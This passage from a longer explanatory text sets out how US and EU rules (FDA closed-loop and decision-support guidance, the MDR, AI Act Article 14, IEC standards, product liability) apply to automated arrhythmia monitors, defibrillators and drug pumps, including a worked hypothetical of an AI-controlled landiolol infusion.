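The FDA groups hazards by whether they come from the patient, the equipment or the user. A patient's response to a drug can change with the illness or with other treatments, so the FDA wants manufacturers to plan for the worst plausible cases. It also asks them to identify where the device departs from normal care, for example by relying on a single measurement when clinicians would assess the whole patient. Many clinicians object to treatment based on the ECG alone for the same reason. The FDA treats this reliance as a risk that the manufacturer has to analyse and control, rather than a reason to rule out the device.

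A sensor accurate enough for a monitor may not be accurate enough for a controller. Many of the San Francisco alarms were false, so a company that connected such a monitor to a drug pump could not assume its readings were safe to use for treatment just because the FDA had cleared it as a monitor. The FDA recommends checking past recalls and problem reports for any existing device that becomes part of a closed loop.

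The FDA also names four ways automation can affect users. They may develop automation bias, watch the machine less closely because they expect no errors (complacency), lose track of how the patient is doing (loss of situational awareness), or get out of practice at making the decision themselves (skill degradation).

Even a controller that works perfectly can hide an illness. Suppose a patient with atrial fibrillation (AF) starts to bleed internally while an automatic pump is giving a drug to slow the heart. The bleeding would normally raise the heart rate and set off an alarm, but the pump may keep the rate near its target by giving more and more of the drug. The FDA therefore recommends that the device show how much treatment it is giving and has given, with an alarm if necessary.

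### Fallback modes and limits

When a closed-loop device detects a fault, it should switch to a fallback mode. The FDA's example is a drug pump whose sensor has come off. The pump could continue at a preset rate while reporting why it switched, how much drug it had delivered and what the patient's vital signs had been. Continuing the infusion makes sense if the drug is unsafe to stop suddenly, but if the drug can lower blood pressure, stopping the pump may be safer.

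In either case, the device should not obstruct a clinician who takes over, and the manufacturer has to allow for the time the takeover requires. When the automatic mode resumes, the device should prompt for any treatment the clinician gave in the meantime. Otherwise it could exceed its own dose limit without detecting it.

The FDA suggests limits on the rate of delivery, the total dose and the speed of change. The total should include any drug the body has not yet responded to. The simple heart-rate controller that overshot its target had no such limit.

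The device should also log its settings, its changes of mode and the number of times a clinician intervened. A hospital could then check whether clinicians ever intervene.

### Testing the machine and the person watching it

No company could test every dangerous combination of illness, drug and equipment fault on patients. The FDA accepts computer simulation as a supplement to animal and clinical studies, and sometimes as an alternative. In a fully virtual test, the patient, the sensor and the pump are all simulated. In "hardware-in-the-loop" testing, the real device treats a simulated patient, which can expose delays and mechanical limits that a fully virtual test would miss.

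The simulated patient has to be realistic. The FDA recommends checking its predictions against data not used to build it. The agency also expects the model used for testing to generally differ from the one used to design the controller, because a controller will do well on the model it was designed on. Animal studies need a similar justification. For the beta-blocker loop tested in six dogs, the developers would have to explain why dogs with heart failure caused by rapid pacing respond enough like intensive care patients.

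Manufacturers sometimes deal with a remaining hazard by telling users to watch the patient and stop the device if something goes wrong. The FDA recommends that they support such an instruction with test results showing that "reliance on user intervention constitutes an adequate risk control measure". This is probably the most important recommendation in the guidance for anyone who favours a clinician on the loop, because it means that supervision should be tested like any other part of the device that can fail.

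Those tests usually take place in a simulated setting. The FDA warns that some automation errors may appear only in real use, so a manufacturer may also have to test the device in a clinic. Participants should receive the same training as ordinary users.

The guidance sets no pass mark for these tests. In its general advice on usability testing, the FDA recommends at least 15 people from each main group of users. Suppose 15 nurses all stop a faulty infusion in time. If the true failure rate were 18%, there would still be about a one in 20 chance of that perfect result:

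0.82¹⁵ ≈ 0.05

A manufacturer would need to test about 300 nurses without a single failure to show, with the same confidence, that fewer than 1% would fail. Small usability tests are good for exposing design flaws, such as a stop button that nobody can find, but they are weak evidence that supervision makes a dangerous device safe.

The FDA suggests that training may need to go beyond operating the controls and let trainees experience automation failures, missing warnings, rare emergencies and their own complacency. For example, a trainer could let a simulated pump run normally for an hour and then disconnect the arterial line without setting off an alarm, so that nurses practise spotting errors they seldom meet on the ward.

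### How the United States classes alarms and defibrillators

The FDA puts devices into three classes by risk. Most class II devices reach the market through a 510(k) notification, in which the manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Class III devices generally need premarket approval, for which the manufacturer must provide evidence that the device itself is reasonably safe and effective.

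| Device | Class | Usual route | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedside arrhythmia detector and alarm | II | 510(k) | Accuracy on labelled ECG recordings, alarm tests |
| Manual external defibrillator | II | 510(k) | Electrical and performance tests |
| Automated external defibrillator (AED) | III | Premarket approval | Rhythm-recognition tests, reliability data, clinical evidence |
| Wearable defibrillator | III | Premarket approval | Clinical studies, detection and reliability tests |
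| Implantable cardioverter-defibrillator (ICD) | III | Premarket approval | Clinical studies, detection and reliability tests |

A manual defibrillator can deliver the same shock as an AED, but its operator has to interpret the rhythm. The FDA's definition of an AED includes both models that shock by themselves and models that advise a rescuer to press a button, so requiring a button press doesn't move the device into a lower class. The FDA regulates software that interprets the rhythm and recommends a shock much as it regulates software that also delivers the shock.

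For years, AEDs reached the market through 510(k) notifications, without premarket approval, even though they were in class III. The FDA ended this in 2015, after receiving about 72,000 reports of AED failures in just under ten years. Manufacturers had also carried out 111 recalls, affecting more than two million devices. The main concern was reliability, including faulty components and poor control of manufacturing. Premarket approval lets the FDA inspect a factory before the device goes on sale and review later changes. It doesn't always require a new trial, and makers of existing AEDs could use earlier clinical studies.

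The Powerheart AECD went through the 510(k) route, which helps explain why a few small trials were enough for clearance. A new bedside device of this kind would almost certainly need premarket approval, because it analyses the ECG and shocks the patient automatically.

The usual accuracy targets for AEDs would also be too low for a bedside device. In 1997, the American Heart Association recommended that AED software recognise more than 90% of coarse ventricular fibrillation (VF) and correctly withhold a shock for more than 99% of normal rhythms. These targets are reasonable for a device that a rescuer attaches to someone who has collapsed, but at 99%, a device that checked the rhythm all day would produce dozens of false detections.

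### When decision-support software counts as a device

Some software only gives advice. In 2016, Congress removed part of it from the legal definition of a medical device, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains where the agency now draws the line. The current text dates from 29 January 2026. Software for health professionals falls outside the definition only if it meets all four of these conditions:

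1. It does not analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a signal or pattern from equipment such as an ECG machine.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a diagnosis, a test result or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports the professional's decision or makes recommendations, and does not direct the decision.
4. The professional can independently review the reasons for a recommendation and so does not have to rely mainly on the software.

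A program that detects arrhythmias from the ECG fails the first condition, because the FDA treats the waveform as a pattern. In the FDA's examples, software that examines just five successive intervals between heartbeats and suggests follow-up tests is a device, and so is software that looks for deterioration in hourly heart-rate and oxygen readings. A doctor's written report of AF, however, is medical information. A program that used the report to produce a ranked list of treatments could avoid regulation as a device if it met the other conditions, including a clear explanation of its reasons.

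The FDA recently relaxed its approach to software that gives only one recommendation. It still counts such software as a device, but does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets all the other conditions.

The FDA treats software that raises time-critical alarms as a medical device, even if it does not analyze an ECG. Its example is software that searches a patient's medical information for signs of stroke or sepsis and alerts a clinician. A clinician who has to act at once is unlikely to have time to examine the reasons for the alert. The agency adds that automation bias increases when a decision is urgent, because people have less time to consider other information. This bias can lead them to follow bad advice or miss a problem that the software did not mention.

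In 2022, the FDA treated urgency as part of the condition about recommendations. Faruq and Deoras (2026), two FDA officials, explain in their presentation *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* that it now belongs under the condition about independent review. This seems more logical, since an urgent recommendation is still a recommendation. They explain that the FDA largely does not regulate software that estimates a patient's future risk of a cardiovascular event, but does regulate software that predicts one in the next 24 hours, because a clinician may not have time to check the prediction.

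The FDA therefore does not accept a clinician's hurried approval as a substitute for regulating the machine. But it may expect too much of clinicians who have time to review the machine's advice. Physicians sometimes leave a computer's false diagnosis of AF uncorrected even when they have no deadline. Software that ranks AF treatments could put a beta-blocker first for a patient with an extra conducting pathway, and a doctor might approve it without noticing the danger. The mistake could be fatal, yet the FDA would probably not have reviewed the software.

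### Europe's highest risk class

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), usually called the Medical Device Regulation, sorts devices into four main classes: I, IIa, IIb and III. Rule 22 in its Annex VIII puts devices that diagnose and treat, such as closed-loop systems and AEDs, in class III if the diagnosis "significantly determines" how the device manages the patient.

The rule applies whether the treatment is a shock or a drug. A bedside arrhythmia monitor is normally in class IIb, because a dangerous change in rhythm could harm the patient immediately. Letting the monitor control a pump would move the combined system into class III, even if the software that reads the rhythm stayed the same.

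For a class III device, a notified body (an independent organisation designated by a national authority) examines the manufacturer's quality system and technical documents. The manufacturer normally also has to carry out a clinical investigation, with exceptions such as when it has modified its own existing device.

Europe has no equivalent of the American exemption for advice that a doctor can review. Software that gives advice about treating an individual patient is generally a medical device there. It falls into class IIa or higher, depending on how much harm a wrong decision could cause, and can reach class III if the decision could cause death.

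### Human oversight under the AI Act

A device that uses AI will also have to comply with the EU's AI Act of 2024. The act covers systems that infer how to produce an output from the information they receive, but not those that only carry out rules written by people. It would cover a neural network that identifies AF, but probably not the Powerheart, which uses fixed thresholds. Medical AI counts as high-risk if it is a device or a safety component of one, and if device law also requires an outside assessment.

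Article 14 of the act requires manufacturers to design high-risk AI so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it goes wrong, and interpret its output. They must also be able to ignore or reverse a decision, and to stop the system safely. The act also requires manufacturers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias. Hospitals must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

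None of this requires a person to approve each treatment. Article 14 requires confirmation by two people only for certain biometric identification systems. For other AI, the safeguards must match the risk, the setting and how independently the system acts. A pump that a nurse can stop at any time could comply.

It is harder to decide whether a ten-second countdown before a shock provides effective oversight. Article 14 sets no minimum time, and a nurse outside the room could do very little in ten seconds. A manufacturer might reasonably argue that, for VF, most of the oversight happens earlier, when a doctor chooses the patient and the settings. Nobody has yet tested that argument on an automatic shock device.

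### New dates and unfinished reforms

Article 14 does not yet bind the makers of medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules for AI in regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028. The EU said it did so because technical standards and national oversight bodies were late.

The amended act also lets a manufacturer that has lawfully sold even one unit of a model before the deadline keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, which could affect some state-run hospitals. A company that sold its first AI-controlled pump to a private clinic in July 2028 might therefore avoid Article 14 for years, although it would still have to satisfy the device rules.

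Article 14 could also become narrower before it applies. The European Union has told the European Commission to specify by 2 August 2027 where manufacturers may follow parts of device law instead of the AI Act. The Commission may limit the human-oversight rules, among other rules, if device law protects patients at least as well. The Commission must also publish guidelines by 1 August 2027 on how to combine the two sets of rules.

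A larger change is under negotiation. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026), the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would make device law the primary framework for medical AI. The proposal would move medical devices to the part of the AI Act's product list where most of the Act's requirements, including Article 14, do not apply directly. The industry association MedTech Europe reports that the European Parliament wanted a similar change in this year's amendments, but the Council, which represents national governments, insisted on keeping both sets of rules.

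The proposal would also amend the annex that contains the classification rules (European Commission, *Annexes to the Proposal for a Regulation*, 2025), so manufacturers can't treat the current classes as settled. According to the Council of the European Union (2026), national officials began examining the text article by article in March 2026, and Parliament aims to vote on its position in early 2027. Rule 22 and the 2028 date for Article 14 remain unchanged for now.

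### What the technical standards add

Laws and guidance mostly describe aims, so engineers use technical standards for the details. The FDA recommends two from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC).

IEC 60601-1-10 covers the development of closed-loop controllers. A manufacturer following it has to specify how the device should respond, identify what could disturb it, and plan for a fallback mode. It also has to log what the device does and tell users how it works and where its limits are. The standard gives engineers common measures of performance, including:

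- **Response and settling time:** how quickly the patient reaches the target and stays close to it.
- **Relative overshoot:** how far the patient goes past the target, compared with the intended change.
- **Steady-state deviation:** how far from the target the patient remains once things have settled.

In the earlier heart-rate example, the controller was meant to lower the rate by 40 beats a minute, from 150 to 110. With a 20-minute lag, the rate fell to 74, 36 below the target, so the relative overshoot was 36 ÷ 40, or 90%. Reducing the gain avoided the overshoot but made the response much slower.

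The standard cannot be used to determine which of these is better for a particular patient, and the manufacturer has to choose acceptable values and justify them. Good performance figures also do not show that 110 was the right target. A drug loop could meet every specification and still repeat the mistake behind the CAST trial, which was to assume that correcting a measurement would improve the patient's outcome.

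The alarm standard, IEC 60601-1-8, ranks each alarm by how serious the harm could be and how soon it could happen, and gives high, medium and low priorities different sounds and lights. A problem that could kill the patient within minutes gets a high-priority alarm. The standard also requires a visible sign when someone has switched an alarm off, although staff may not understand the sign, as happened at Massachusetts General.

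The FDA points out that an alert counts as an alarm under this standard if the manufacturer relies on it to control a risk. An AECD's warning that it is about to shock would qualify, because the nurse needs it to cancel the shock. The manufacturer would therefore have to test whether nurses notice and understand the warning.

The alarm standard does not limit how many false alarms a monitor may give. It leaves reducing them to manufacturers and hospitals. In the United States, hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission must have a policy on alarms.

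### One pump under both systems

A hypothetical bedside monitor uses a neural network to detect AF. If the heart rate stays above 130 for ten minutes and blood pressure is adequate, the monitor starts an infusion of landiolol, the short-acting beta-blocker, and adjusts the dose to bring the rate towards 110. A doctor sets the limits for each patient in advance, and the nurse can stop the pump at any time.

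The manufacturer could also sell simpler versions, and the rules would change with each one.

| Version | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Uses a doctor's written diagnosis of AF to list treatments, with reasons | Probably not a device | Device, class IIa or higher |
| Detects AF from the ECG and sounds an alarm | Class II | Usually class IIb |
| Detects AF and recommends a dose for a nurse to start | Device, class depends on its use and risk | Class IIa to III, depending on the possible harm |
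| Detects AF and starts the infusion | Class III unless the FDA agrees to a lower class | Class III |

In the United States, the automatic version would probably have no equivalent on the market, so it would start in class III. The manufacturer could ask for a lower class through a De Novo request, by showing that specific controls would make the device reasonably safe. The FDA granted such a request for automatic insulin-dosing software in 2019. Safety would be harder to show for a device giving an ICU drug that can make blood pressure fall within minutes, and the manufacturer would probably need a clinical trial for either class.

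Its application would have to explain how a program that measures only the ECG and blood pressure can replace a doctor who also looks for infection, bleeding and low potassium. The simplest answer would be to require the doctor to rule these out before switching the pump on, and to have the pump switch off after a few hours unless someone repeats the check. The pump would also have to keep within the dose limits on the drug's label. If the arterial line came loose, the pump should probably stop the infusion and alert the nurse, because it could no longer detect a fall in pressure.

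If the manufacturer expected the nurse to notice hidden bleeding, it would need to test whether nurses do, using a simulated patient whose heart rate stays on target while the dose keeps rising. If many of them missed the bleeding, the manufacturer would have to add an alarm for the rising dose or limit how long the pump could run.

In Europe, Rule 22 would put the pump in class III, and a notified body would review it before it went on sale. Under the present law, the pump would also have to meet Article 14 if the first unit went on sale after 2 August 2028. A stop button, a clear display of the dose and training on the detector's weak points would cover much of what the article requires. The hospital would have to choose supervisors with the authority to stop the pump, so a nurse who needed a doctor's permission to do so would not qualify.

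### Who is liable when it errs

Suppose the pump correctly detects AF in a patient after surgery, but the heart is fast because he is bleeding. The landiolol slows it, his blood pressure collapses and he suffers brain damage. His family could have a claim against several parties:

- the manufacturer, if a reasonable design would have stopped the pump or raised an alarm as the dose climbed
- the doctor, if she switched the pump on without looking for bleeding
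- the nurse, if a clear warning sounded and he ignored it without good reason
- the hospital, if it had not trained him or had given him too many patients to watch

The device's log would be important evidence because it should record what the pump measured, what it delivered and when it warned anyone. The manufacturer's own user tests could matter too. If a third of nurses had missed the same problem in a simulation, the company would find it hard to blame this nurse.

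In the United States, the outcome could depend on how the pump reached the market. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal law blocks most state-law claims about the design or labelling of a device that has premarket approval. Patients can still sue if the manufacturer broke the FDA's requirements. Manufacturers of devices cleared through a 510(k) notification have much less protection, under the court's 1996 decision in *Medtronic v. Lohr*. The law on De Novo devices is less settled.

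Stricter FDA review may therefore make it harder for an injured patient to sue the manufacturer, leaving the doctor and the hospital easier to sue. For any device with premarket approval, the same federal barrier would probably apply to state liability laws of the kind the American Medical Association wants, so the association might need Congress to act.

A new Product Liability Directive will give European patients a stronger claim against manufacturers. It covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026 and expressly includes software. The family would have to show that the pump was defective and caused the injury, but not that the company was careless. A court could order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and could presume a defect if the family showed that one was likely but the technology made it excessively difficult to prove.

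A court would also presume a defect if the pump did not meet a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury. Once Article 14 applies, a pump designed without a workable way for the nurse to oversee it could be presumed defective for that reason. Claims against the doctor, the nurse or the hospital would still depend on national law, which usually requires proof of negligence.
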